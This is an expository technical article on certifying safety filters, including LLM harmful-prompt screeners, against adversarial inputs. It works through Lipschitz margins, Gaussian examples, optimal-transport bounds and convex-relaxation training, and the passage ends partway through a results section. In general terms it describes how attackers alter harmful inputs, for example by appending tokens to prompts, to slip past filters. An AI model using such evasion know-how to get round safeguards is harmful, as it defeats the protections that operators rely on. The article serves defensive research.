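# One-sided and cost-sensitive robustness certification for safety filters

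## What a one-sided certificate guarantees

A safety filter labels inputs as harmful or benign and blocks the harmful ones. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners and the classifiers that screen prompts before a language model answers them. An attacker can often get a harmful input past such a filter by changing it slightly, for example by adding a few words to an email or a faint pattern to an image. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the filter's label for a given input. Most research on certificates aims to protect inputs of every class. A one-sided certificate proves that no change up to the stated size can make the filter label a given harmful input as benign, but it guarantees nothing about benign inputs. Defenders accept this weaker guarantee in the hope of a filter that blocks fewer legitimate inputs or needs less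 computing time.

### A filter, its errors and the attacker's budget

Suppose a platform screens uploaded images for content that breaks its rules. For each upload $x$, the filter computes a score $s(x)$, which is higher for content that looks more harmful. It flags the upload if the score is at least a threshold $t$, here 1, and passes it otherwise. Passing a harmful upload is a false negative, and flagging a benign one is a false positive. The benign pass rate is the share of unattacked benign inputs that the filter passes, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Clean accuracy is the share of all unattacked test inputs, harmful and benign, that the filter classifies correctly. If most of the test inputs are harmful, clean accuracy can be high even when the benign pass rate is low.

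The perturbation budget is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, it is usually a maximum distance between the original and the altered version, calculated from the changes to individual pixels. For text, it may be a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker can add. In practice, the attacker is limited by the need to keep the altered input harmful, and the budget is often a crude approximation of that limit. Zhang and Evans (2018) use a pixel-distance budget in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, but concede that such distances do not adequately measure what people see as similar.

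The certified radius of an input is the size of change up to which a proof rules out a flipped verdict. One way to get such a proof is to bound how fast the score can move. If the score never changes by more than $L$ for each unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant of the score), then a flagged upload stays flagged under every change up to

$$r(x) = \frac{s(x) - t}{L}.$$

If $L = 1$ for the image filter, an upload that scores 1.2 has a certified radius of 0.2, and one that scores 1.5 has a radius of 0.5. The nearest image that gets through may be further away than the certified radius, because the bound assumes that the score falls at its maximum rate the whole way.

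### Why many attackers push only one way

A harmful-to-benign attack changes a harmful input so that the filter classifies it as benign, and a benign-to-harmful attack does the reverse. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalized this difference long before anyone certified a neural network. It modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones, and who gains only when the classifier labels a malicious message as innocent. The model penalizes the adversary for each alteration, since a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

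Their experiments show that an attack can increase one kind of error without increasing the other. One test used a corpus from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Without an attack, naive Bayes, a standard filter of the time that adds up the evidence from each word separately, missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481, but the number of legitimate messages it blocked stayed at two. A second classifier, which accounted for the spammer's best strategy, reduced the misses to 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. That result had no certificate and depended on the spammer behaving as the model predicted, with costs that were given to the classifier.

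Computer security supplied the general vocabulary soon afterwards. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separated integrity attacks on learning systems, in which intrusions pass as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. The same group's *The security of machine learning* (2010) tied the two terms more closely to the two errors. An integrity attack lets harm in through false negatives, while an availability attack usually keeps legitimate users out through false positives. The group also distinguished attackers who tamper with the training data from those who only send crafted inputs to a finished classifier. A one-sided certificate defends against integrity attacks that use crafted inputs, but not against poisoned training data.

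Many filters seem to face mainly integrity attacks. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) lists spam, malware detection, hate-speech removal, insurance claims and financial fraud as examples. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a certificate for harmful prompts to language models. They chose not to certify safe prompts because, they argue, a user is unlikely to disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one only to have the model refuse it.

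That argument holds as long as the person who alters the input is also the one who sent it, but it fails when somebody else gains from the blocking. Barreno and colleagues describe a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block sales traffic to a competitor's web shop. The one-way assumption therefore depends on who attacks a particular filter and what they want from it, so a defender has to check it case by case.

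The error attackers try to cause can differ from the one that does the operator more harm. In malware detection they are the same, and Zhang and Evans motivate their work by noting that calling a malicious program benign does more harm than the reverse. In spam filtering, however, Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam message through, because users can easily ignore one more piece of spam but may suffer badly from losing a legitimate email. Attackers try to cause false negatives, but an operator with those penalties worries mostly about false positives. A one-sided certificate against false negatives would leave that operator worse off if it came with many more blocked legitimate emails, even though it covers the error every attacker tries to cause.

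### The two guarantees side by side

The filter's verdict on $x$ is $f(x)$, and $B(x)$ is the set of everything the attacker can turn $x$ into within the budget, including $x$ itself. A symmetric certificate requires a proof of robustness for both harmful and harmless inputs, while a one-sided certificate requires it only for harmful ones.

| True class of the original $x$ | One-sided certificate | Symmetric certificate |
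|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $f(x') = \text{harmful}$ for every $x' \in B(x)$ | $f(x') = \text{harmful}$ for every $x' \in B(x)$ |
| Benign | no condition | $f(x') = \text{benign}$ for every $x' \in B(x)$ |

With a budget of 0.5, the bound on the image filter's score certifies a harmful upload if it scores at least 1.5. The symmetric guarantee also requires a benign upload to score below 0.5 to be certified. A benign upload that scores 0.8 passes the filter in ordinary use but does not meet this requirement. The one-sided guarantee has no requirement for benign uploads.

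The harmful class is here the sensitive class, the one whose inputs need certificates. Pfrommer and colleagues define the certified radius for any input that the classifier places in the sensitive class, whatever the input really is. A benign image that the filter flags by mistake therefore has a radius too, and what the proof establishes in its case is that small changes will not get it unblocked. For this reason the figure of interest counts only inputs that are truly harmful. Let $H$ be the set of harmful inputs in a test set. Then

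$$\text{certified harmful rate} = \frac{\#\{x \in H : f(x') = \text{harmful for every } x' \in B(x)\}}{\#H}.$$

A filter that flags everything has a certified harmful rate of 100 per cent. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that as the threshold shifts without limit in favour of the sensitive class, the certified radii become infinite and accuracy on the other class falls to zero. A certified harmful rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the benign pass rate. The fairest way to compare two filters is to set both to the same certified harmful rate under the same perturbation budget and see which one passes more benign inputs. Published work does not always do this. Pfrommer and colleagues compare classifiers at the threshold where clean accuracy is equal on the two classes, because tracing the whole trade-off for the conventional baselines would take too much computation.

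Zhang and Evans use a cost matrix to extend the notation to filters with more than two classes. Each row is a true class, each column is a verdict, and each entry is the cost of an attacker making an input of that class receive that verdict. A zero means that this attack doesn't need to be prevented. For a binary filter with a one-sided guarantee, only one entry is nonzero.

| True class | Verdict: harmful | Verdict: benign |
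|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 |

Putting a 1 in the lower left cell as well gives the symmetric guarantee. With ten classes, the matrix has 90 cells off the diagonal, and a defender can mark any of them. An input counts as certified if no change within the budget can move it to a verdict with a non-zero cost in its row. Zhang and Evans measure failure as the share of inputs from the costly classes that are not certified. In the two-class table above, that share is one minus the certified harmful rate. The matrix can also hold graded costs instead of zeros and ones, and a developer can use the matrix to train a classifier.

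The zeros in the benign row mean that an attack on a benign input carries no cost in the calculation. Training still penalizes ordinary false positives, because Zhang and Evans include classification accuracy on unaltered inputs as a separate term in their objective.

### The original input and the altered one

A certificate of either kind covers an original input and every version of it that an attacker could produce using the allowed changes. The defender has the originals during testing, but in operation the filter receives only what the attacker sends, which limits the guarantee's usefulness.

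Suppose someone has a harmful image that scores 1.2, which the filter would flag, and the budget is 0.5. The attacker alters the image within the budget until it scores 0.7, then uploads it. The filter passes it because 0.7 is below the threshold of 1. No guarantee has failed, because the original had a certified radius of only 0.2 and so had no certificate at a budget of 0.5. But the operator sees only an upload that scores 0.7, and plenty of harmless uploads score the same. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for detectors that try to spot altered inputs. The defender does not know whether an input is clean or altered, and cannot see the original if it was altered.

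The certified radius also doesn't help with deciding whether to block an upload. A one-sided certificate gives a radius only for flagged inputs, which the filter has already stopped. The uploads that might be disguised are among those it passed, and these have no radius.

The operator can report the share of harmful test images that are certified. If 80 per cent hold a certificate at a budget of 0.5, no attacker who keeps to that budget can get any of those images through, whatever the method. For new harmful images, the figure is an estimate whose accuracy depends on how closely the test set resembles what people actually upload. An attacker with a large stock of harmful images can also try them all and keep those that get through, none of which will be certified, however high the rate was in testing.

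The guarantee does not cover harmful inputs that the filter misses without any attack. Kumar and colleagues wrap an existing harmful-prompt filter in a procedure and prove that, for attacks within the budget, the procedure's detection rate on attacked prompts is at least the filter's own detection rate on the same prompts unaltered. When they used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it recognised 92 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, so the certified rate is 92 per cent, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the remaining 8 per cent. DistilBERT, a smaller text classifier that they trained for the task, recognised all of 120 harmful test prompts. They measured the certified rate without running any attacks, by counting how many unaltered harmful prompts the filter caught.

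### Flagging everything within reach of a harmful input

An operator worried about the upload that scored 0.7 might treat as harmful every input that could be an altered version of something the filter would flag. Alterations within the budget change the image filter's score by at most 0.5, so an upload that scores below 0.5 cannot have started at 1 or more, and the operator only needs to flag scores of 0.5 and above. This catches the disguised image at 0.7. But it is the same as lowering the filter's threshold from 1 to 0.5, so it also blocks every benign upload that scores between the two.

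A separate attack detector leads to the same result. Zhang and colleagues prove that an altered input that has crossed the boundary cannot be far past it. For the image filter, the altered image's distance below the threshold is at most the budget minus the original's distance above it. With a budget of 0.5 and an original 0.2 above the threshold, the limit is 0.3, which is exactly how far below the threshold the disguised image lies. The operator does not know how far above the threshold the original was, so a detector that must catch every successful attack has to assume it was right at the threshold and reject the whole band from 0.5 to 1.

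If a filter has a certificate for a harmful input $x$, then by definition it flags everything in $B(x)$, including any benign inputs. No better design can avoid these false positives without giving up the certificate. How much they matter in practice depends on how many benign inputs lie that close to harmful ones.

Guarding against extra tokens added to the end of a prompt seems to block very few safe prompts. The procedure of Kumar and colleagues deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a set maximum, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If any of them looks harmful, it blocks the prompt. In effect, it checks every original prompt the attacker could have started from. With up to 20 deletions, it still passed 97 per cent of unattacked safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98 per cent with DistilBERT. It also handles fewer prompts per unit of computing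 time, because a safe prompt now takes up to 21 runs of the filter instead of one.

The benign pass rate falls further as the budget grows. When the attacker may insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, the filter must check many more candidate originals, so one is more likely to look harmful by accident. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in that setting. DistilBERT lost little accuracy, passing all 120 safe prompts with no deletions and 118 (98.3 per cent) with up to 30. They attribute this to its training, which included shortened versions of safe prompts labelled as safe.

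Dalvi and colleagues also reasoned backwards from the message received to the messages it might originally have been, and their classifier blocked less legitimate mail than before. However, they weighted each possible original by its probability. A certificate cannot do this because it must also hold for improbable originals.

Detectors can reject a much larger share of clean images than of clean prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested one of their detectors on a standard network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The detector guards against any change of class, and only some of its rejections carry a formal proof. At a distance budget of 0.5, it rejected 93.6 per cent of clean images. When the network was instead trained on attacked images, which tends to push clean images away from the boundary between classes, the figure fell to 32.2 per cent, and the detector still caught at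 least 99 per cent of successful attacks. The budget was the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the change in training.

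## When dropping the benign guarantee raises benign accuracy: a worked example

A filter sometimes passes more benign inputs when its designer stops certifying them, and two small examples show when this happens. The examples use invented numbers and assume that the filter's measurements follow normal (Gaussian) distributions that the defender knows exactly. They illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate what a real filter would gain.

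### One score and a movable threshold

Suppose a filter computes one score for each input. Benign scores follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow $N(3,1)$. As before, the filter flags scores of at least $t$ and the attacker can shift a score by up to 0.5, so harmful inputs are certified from $t + 0.5$ upwards and benign ones below $t - 0.5$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, then

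$$\text{certified harmful rate} = \Phi(2.5 - t), \qquad \text{benign pass rate} = \Phi(t), \qquad \text{certified benign share} = \Phi(t - 0.5).$$

A defender who wants symmetric certificates, and who cares equally about both classes, minimizes the sum of the two uncertified shares:

$$[1 - \Phi(2.5 - t)] + [1 - \Phi(t - 0.5)].$$

The minimum is at $t = 1.5$, halfway between 0.5 and 2.5. At that threshold, 84.1 per cent of each class has a certificate ($\Phi(1)$), and the filter passes 93.3 per cent of unattacked benign inputs ($\Phi(1.5)$).

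For a one-sided certificate, the second bracket becomes $1 - \Phi(t)$, because a benign input now has to pass only when it is unaltered. The minimum moves to $t = 1.25$, halfway between 0 and 2.5. The certified harmful rate and the benign pass rate are then both $\Phi(1.25) = 89.4$ per cent.

The benign pass rate fell from 93.3 to 89.4 per cent when the defender stopped certifying benign inputs and lowered the threshold to raise the certified harmful rate. Lowering the symmetric filter's threshold to 1.25 would have had the same effect, since the two filters use the same score. A certified harmful rate of $c$ requires a threshold of $2.5 - \Phi^{-1}(c)$, and that threshold determines the benign pass rate. The one-sided approach therefore gives no higher benign pass rate at an equal certified harmful rate. Pfrommer and colleagues liken this kind of trade-off to the receiver operating characteristic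 curve, which plots a detector's hits against its false alarms; with a fixed score, the defender can only move along the curve.

A change in how an evaluator counts can still look like an improvement. The filter at 1.5 has a benign figure of 84.1 per cent if the evaluator counts only benign inputs with certificates, and 93.3 per cent if the evaluator counts every benign input that passes, although the filter's verdicts are the same in both cases.

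The weight given to each class also moves the threshold. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the threshold that minimizes the overall error rate when an attacker can alter inputs of both classes and one class is rarer. In one example, the class means are −1 and 1, the attacker's budget is 0.5, and the rarer class makes up a fifth of all inputs. Suppose the rarer class is the harmful one, with its mean at 1. The formula puts the threshold at 0.69 without an attacker and at 1.39 with one. At the higher threshold, the filter flags only 35 per cent of unaltered harmful inputs, down from 62 per cent, because protecting the many benign inputs reduces total errors more than catching the few harmful ones does.

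With the one-sided objective and the same class sizes, the threshold comes back down to 0.67. The filter flags 63 per cent of unaltered harmful inputs, but its benign pass rate falls from 99.1 to 95.3 per cent, which is again movement along a single curve.

### Ten features and a choice of weights

A filter's designer chooses how to compute the score as well as where to put the threshold. Suppose the filter now measures ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Benign inputs average 0 on all ten. Harmful inputs average 2.5 on the first feature, which is strong evidence, and 0.9 on each of the other nine, which are weak evidence separately but informative together. The attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.5 at once.

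The filter's score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_i \ge 0$ whose squares add up to 1, so the score has standard deviation 1. If $g_i$ is the gap between the class means on feature $i$, the average harmful score is $\sum w_i g_i$. The attacker does the most damage by lowering every feature by 0.5, which lowers the score by $0.5 \sum w_i$.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the error of such a classifier under attack as a sum of two terms, one for each class. Both terms contain this penalty, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. A one-sided certificate needs the penalty only in the harmful term. The distance left between the two average scores after the attack is therefore

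$$D_{\text{one-sided}} = \sum w_i (g_i - 0.5), \qquad D_{\text{symmetric}} = \sum w_i (g_i - 1.0).$$

The symmetric version subtracts 0.5 twice, once for harmful inputs moving down and once for benign inputs moving up. In each case the best weights maximize the distance. Because the squared weights must add up to 1, the best weights are proportional to their brackets, or zero where the bracket is negative. The distance is then the square root of the sum of the squared positive brackets.

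For the one-sided filter, the brackets are 2.0 for the strong feature and 0.4 for each weak one, so

$$D_{\text{one-sided}} = \sqrt{2.0^2 + 9 \times 0.4^2} = \sqrt{5.44} \approx 2.332.$$

A certified harmful rate of 90 per cent requires a threshold 1.282 below the average attacked harmful score, since $\Phi(1.282) = 0.90$. The threshold is therefore $2.332 - 1.282$, which is about 1.051 when calculated from unrounded figures, and the benign pass rate is $\Phi(1.051)$, or about 85.3 per cent.

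For the symmetric filter, the brackets are 1.5 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each of the nine weak ones, so the weak features get no weight and the score is the strong feature alone. The attacked harmful inputs average $2.5 - 0.5 = 2.0$, so the same certified harmful rate of 90 per cent requires a threshold of $2.0 - 1.282 = 0.718$. The benign pass rate is then $\Phi(0.718)$, about 76.4 per cent.

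If there were no attacker, the best weights would be proportional to the full gaps. The distance would be $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 9 \times 0.9^2} = \sqrt{13.54} \approx 3.680$. A filter that detected 90 per cent of harmful inputs would pass $\Phi(2.398)$, about 99.2 per cent, of benign ones. Compared with this, symmetric protection lowers benign accuracy by nearly 23 percentage points in this example, and the one-sided filter recovers about 9 of them.

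The defender gives up some benign certificates in return. The table compares the two filters with a third that uses the no-attacker weights but has a threshold low enough to certify 90 per cent of harmful inputs.

| Weights chosen for | Ratio of strong weight to each weak weight | Benign pass rate | Benign inputs with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 2.5 : 0.9 | 83.1% | 31.5% |
| One-sided certificates | 2.0 : 0.4 | 85.3% | 44.1% |
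| Symmetric certificates | 1.5 : 0 | 76.4% | 58.6% |

Most of the gain over the symmetric filter requires no robust design, since the ordinary weights with a lowered threshold already reach 83.1 per cent. This approach is easy here because the worst attack on a weighted sum is known exactly. It may not be an option for neural networks. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf networks tend to have large Lipschitz constants, which lead to loose guarantees. Still, an evaluator who compares a one-sided filter only with a symmetric one could credit the one-sided design with an improvement that comes mostly from avoiding the symmetric weights.

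Comparing the filters only by certified rate can also mislead, because that rate depends on the threshold. At the equal-accuracy threshold that Pfrommer and colleagues use, the symmetric filter has a clean accuracy of 89.4 per cent and certifies 77.3 per cent of harmful inputs, while the one-sided filter has a clean accuracy of 96.1 per cent and certifies 71.4 per cent. If the defender sets both filters to certify 77.3 per cent of harmful inputs, the one-sided filter passes 94.3 per cent of benign inputs and the symmetric filter passes 89.4 per cent.

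### Why some evidence is usable only one-sidedly

The two filters differ because of the nine weak features. An attacker who can alter only harmful inputs can shrink the gap on a weak feature by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, so harmful inputs still average higher. If benign inputs can also move up by 0.5, they average 0.1 higher than harmful inputs in the worst case. In this model, a feature helps a one-sided filter if its gap is larger than the budget, but helps a symmetric filter only if its gap is larger than twice the budget. The one-sided filter can improve on the symmetric one by using features with gaps between these two thresholds and by giving more suitable weights to features that both can use.

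The gain therefore depends heavily on the budget. The next table keeps the same ten features and a certified harmful rate of 90 per cent.

| Budget per feature | Benign pass rate, one-sided weights | Benign pass rate, symmetric weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.50 | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| 0.70 | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| 0.90 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The gain in benign accuracy is large only in the middle of the range. At 0.25, both filters use all ten features, with slightly different weights. At 0.9, the attacker can erase the weak features even by changing only harmful inputs, so both filters rely on the strong feature.

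The gain in benign accuracy also depends on the weak features being independent. If all nine were copies of one another, they would amount to a single weak feature, and at a budget of 0.5 the one-sided filter would pass 77.6 per cent of benign inputs, barely more than the symmetric filter's 76.4 per cent.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) popularised a model with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the true class, for instance, 95 per cent of the time, and the attacker cannot reverse it. The weak features together allow almost perfect accuracy without an attack. They prove that if the attacker's budget is at least the gap on a weak feature, any classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack.

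A one-sided certificate would not make the weak features usable in that model. The attacker's budget covers the whole gap between the two classes, so the attacker can make the weak features of harmful inputs follow exactly the benign distribution without changing any benign input. The theorem is good evidence that robustness can reduce accuracy, but not that one-sided certificates can recover the lost accuracy.

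Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea with linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the class, whereas the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained standard classifiers on progressively more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. The weakly correlated pixels played a similar role to the weak features in the ten-feature example, although the experiments did not involve one-sided certificates.

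*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) contains an example that shows how large the difference between the two guarantees can be. The evidence is spread evenly over $d$ features, with class means at $\pm 6/\sqrt{d}$ on each, and the attacker can shift every feature by $6/\sqrt{d}$. Without an attacker, a classifier would almost never err. With attacks on both classes, the attacker can move both means to zero, and no classifier does better than giving every input the same label.

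If only harmful inputs can move, their means fall to zero while the benign means stay at $-6/\sqrt{d}$, so the classes are still 6 standard deviations apart. A filter with a threshold halfway between them certifies 99.9 per cent of harmful inputs and passes 99.9 per cent of benign ones. Dan and colleagues did not consider this one-sided version, but it follows from their setup by the same calculation as in the ten-feature example. The case is extreme because every feature's gap is exactly twice the budget.

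They contrast it with a problem that is equally easy without an attacker but has all its evidence in one feature. In that problem, the same budget does almost no harm when $d$ is large, so one-sidedness can recover almost no accuracy. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in its linear models entirely to non-robust features. It leaves open how to identify useful non-robust features and replace them without losing accuracy.

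### When the shape of the budget removes the gain

The ten-feature example limits the attacker on each feature separately. Suppose instead that the budget limits the total Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most damaging attack then lowers the score by the same amount for any weights whose squares add up to 1. Certifying one class subtracts that amount once and certifying both subtracts it twice, but the best weights are the same either way, so both filters use the full gaps as weights. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and a certified harmful rate of 90 per cent, both pass 97.1 per cent of benign inputs. Dropping the benign guarantee therefore doesn't raise benign accuracy here, even though the defender is free to choose the weights.

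Dobriban and colleagues prove a result that extends this beyond weighted sums. They consider two Gaussian classes with equal, independent variation in every direction, and attacks with a Euclidean budget. For any classifier, they construct a linear one that does at least as well both with and without an attack. Its weights are always proportional to the difference between the class means, and only the threshold varies. Their proof bounds the errors on each class separately, so it also covers the combination of a certified harmful rate and a benign pass rate.

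The equality holds because the budget and the variation in the data are both the same in all directions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows more generally that the same classifier is best at every budget size when the shape of the budget matches the spread of the data. If the shapes differ, the best classifier can change with the budget size. They differ in the ten-feature example because the attacker can move inputs within a box, while the data vary equally in all directions.

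### What the theorems prove about the best possible filter

The symmetric weights in the example agree with published results. Bhagoji and colleagues study two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance and an attacker who can alter both. They prove that a linear classifier achieves the lowest possible error of any classifier. When the features are independent with equal variances and the attacker can shift each one by up to the budget, the attacker can erase the class difference in any feature whose mean is closer to the midpoint between the classes than the budget. In the ten-feature example, the weak means are 0.45 from the midpoint and the budget is 0.5, so the best symmetric filter ignores those features. Dobriban and colleagues derive the same weights for classes of unequal size, but prove only that they are optimal among linear classifiers.

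None of these theorems is about one-sided certificates, but one of their proof techniques also applies to them. If the attacker lowers every feature of every harmful input by 0.5, harmful inputs average 2.0 on the strong feature and 0.4 on the weak ones. This shift is within the budget, so any filter with a certified harmful rate of 90 per cent must flag at least 90 per cent of the shifted inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two known distributions apart, gives the smallest share of benign inputs that such a filter must also flag. That share is 14.7 per cent, which is the share that the one-sided weighted sum flags. Its benign pass rate of 85.3 per cent is therefore the highest possible in this example for any filter with that certified rate, including a neural network of any size.

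Dobriban and colleagues use a similar shift of the class means in one of their proofs for three classes. They show that the argument does not solve every three-class problem, because an input in the middle class can be pushed in two directions and no single shift captures both. A filter with only harmful and benign classes does not have this difficulty.

### Half the budget, for any kind of data

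Bhagoji and colleagues also prove a bound that does not need Gaussian data. Take one harmful and one benign input. If the attacker can turn both into the same altered input, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. Pairing up as many such inputs as possible gives a lower bound on the error. The search for the best pairing is an optimal-transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to match one distribution to another. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its members identical and 1 otherwise. For equally common classes, they prove that the lowest possible error under attack is

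$$\frac{1 - C}{2},$$

where $C$ is the lowest average cost of pairing the classes. Some classifier attains this error, so the bound is exact. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of a similar result. They also derive the best classifiers for several one-dimensional problems, including normal classes like those in the one-score example, under attacks on both classes.

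When the budget is an ordinary distance, a harmful input and a benign input conflict under a symmetric guarantee if they lie within two budgets of each other, because each can move up to one budget toward the other. Under a one-sided guarantee, only the harmful input can move, so they conflict only if they lie within one budget of each other. One-sided certification at a given budget is therefore exactly as hard as symmetric certification at half that budget.

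A defender can turn a symmetric filter into a one-sided one. The defender starts with a filter that has symmetric certificates at half the budget, then also flags every input within half a budget of anything that filter flags. A harmful input that had a certificate at half the budget now has one at the full budget. A benign input that had a certificate still passes when unaltered, because the original filter flagged nothing within half a budget of it. In the one-score example, the symmetric filter for a budget of 0.25 has its threshold at 1.5, and lowering the threshold by 0.25 gives the one-sided filter at 1.25. In the ten-feature example, the symmetric weights for a budget of 0.25 and the one-sided weights for a budget of 0.5 are both in the ratio 2.0 to 0.4.

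A symmetric filter designed for half the budget, with its threshold lowered, is therefore a useful baseline for any new one-sided method. If the new method does no better than this baseline at the same certified harmful rate, the baseline gives at least the same advantage over a full-budget symmetric filter without a specialized one-sided design. But for a neural network, it may be impractical to find every input within half a budget of a flagged one. Lowering the threshold according to a Lipschitz bound is easier, but it can flag more benign inputs than necessary.

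The theoretical limit also leaves out much of real classifiers' loss. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for images from two classes in each of three standard datasets, using 2,000 training images per class and Euclidean budgets. Networks trained on attacked images made more errors than the limit required. The difference grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their limit applies to a finite set of images, so the limit for new images could be higher. Still, the difference leaves room for a one-sided filter to gain from easier training as well as from evidence that a symmetric filter cannot use. The Gaussian examples capture only the gain from evidence.

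## Training against a cost matrix with convex relaxation

The worst case is easy to calculate for the weighted sums in the previous examples but much harder to find for a neural network, so a defender needs a way to bound it and train the network against that bound. Zhang and Evans took both the bound and the training method from earlier work on symmetric certificates and added the cost matrix. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe Zhang and Evans's method as the only earlier one that certifies cost-sensitive robustness. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) also weights attacks by cost during training, but its stated aim is to increase the effort an attacker needs, which is a weaker goal than proving robustness.

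### Bounding the worst case of a network

The proof technique comes from *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). It applies to ReLU networks, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The adversarial polytope is the set of all final scores an attacker can produce by changing every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The attacker cannot flip the verdict if no point in that set puts a wrong class ahead of the true one. The set is non-convex and hard to search, so Wong and Kolter search a larger convex set that contains it. Any guarantee that holds throughout the larger set also holds for the original.

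The enlargement happens at each unit. Suppose the weighted sum $a$ entering a unit lies somewhere between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$. The unit's true output is $z = \max(0, a)$, which is a bent line. The relaxation allows any output in the triangle above that line:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le \frac{u(a - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the true output is a straight line over the whole range and the relaxation is exact.

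The margin against a wrong class $j$ is the true class's score minus the score of $j$. Finding the lowest margin in the enlarged set is a linear program, which standard software can solve, but solving one for every image and every wrong class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a companion maximization problem. Any feasible solution to the dual gives a value no higher than the true minimum. They compute one such solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, and its value, $J_j(x)$, is a lower bound on the margin. An image is certified if $J_j(x) \ge 0$ for every wrong class.

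A toy network shows how much each shortcut can lose. Suppose the input is a single number, 0, which the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin is

$$0.9 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x + 0.5).$$

The lowest margin the attacker can reach is 0.4. The linear program gives a lower bound of 0.15, and the fast dual solution gives −0.10. No attack works on this input, but the fast method fails to certify it.

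Wong and Kolter define robust error as the share of test inputs without a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error that any attack within the budget can cause. On MNIST, with each pixel free to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their network had a robust error of 5.82 per cent, and the stronger of the two attacks they tried caused an error of 4.11 per cent. An ordinary network of the same design had a lower error on unaltered digits (1.07 against 1.80 per cent), but the same attack raised its error to 81.68 per cent.

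### A loss that counts only costly changes

Wong and Kolter train the network by putting the bounds $J_j$ in place of the actual margins in cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y_i} e^{-J_j(x_i)}\Big).$$

Every wrong class of every image adds to this loss, and it contains no separate term for accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang and Evans minimize

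$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i) + \alpha \sum_{k} \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq k} C_{kj}\, e^{-J_j(x_i)}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image, $N_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, and $C_{kj}$ is the cost of a change from class $k$ to verdict $j$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the ordinary term and the robust one. When a class has only zeros in its row of the cost matrix, its images contribute $\log 1 = 0$ to the robust term.

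For a filter with one harmful and one benign class, the robust term reduces to $\frac{\alpha}{N_H}\sum \log(1 + e^{-J(x)})$, where the sum covers only the $N_H$ harmful training inputs.

With graded costs, Zhang and Evans measure failure by the robust cost. For each image of a costly class, they add up the costs of every change of class that the bound does not rule out, then average over those images. The result depends on the scale of the matrix, so it is comparable only between networks tested on the same matrix.

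### Results on digits and photographs

For MNIST, Zhang and Evans used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a budget of 0.2 per pixel. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger network with four convolutional layers and a budget of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The baseline for each dataset was a network of the same design trained with Wong and Kolter's loss. These baselines misclassified 3.39 per cent of unaltered test images on MNIST and 31.80 per cent on CIFAR-10.

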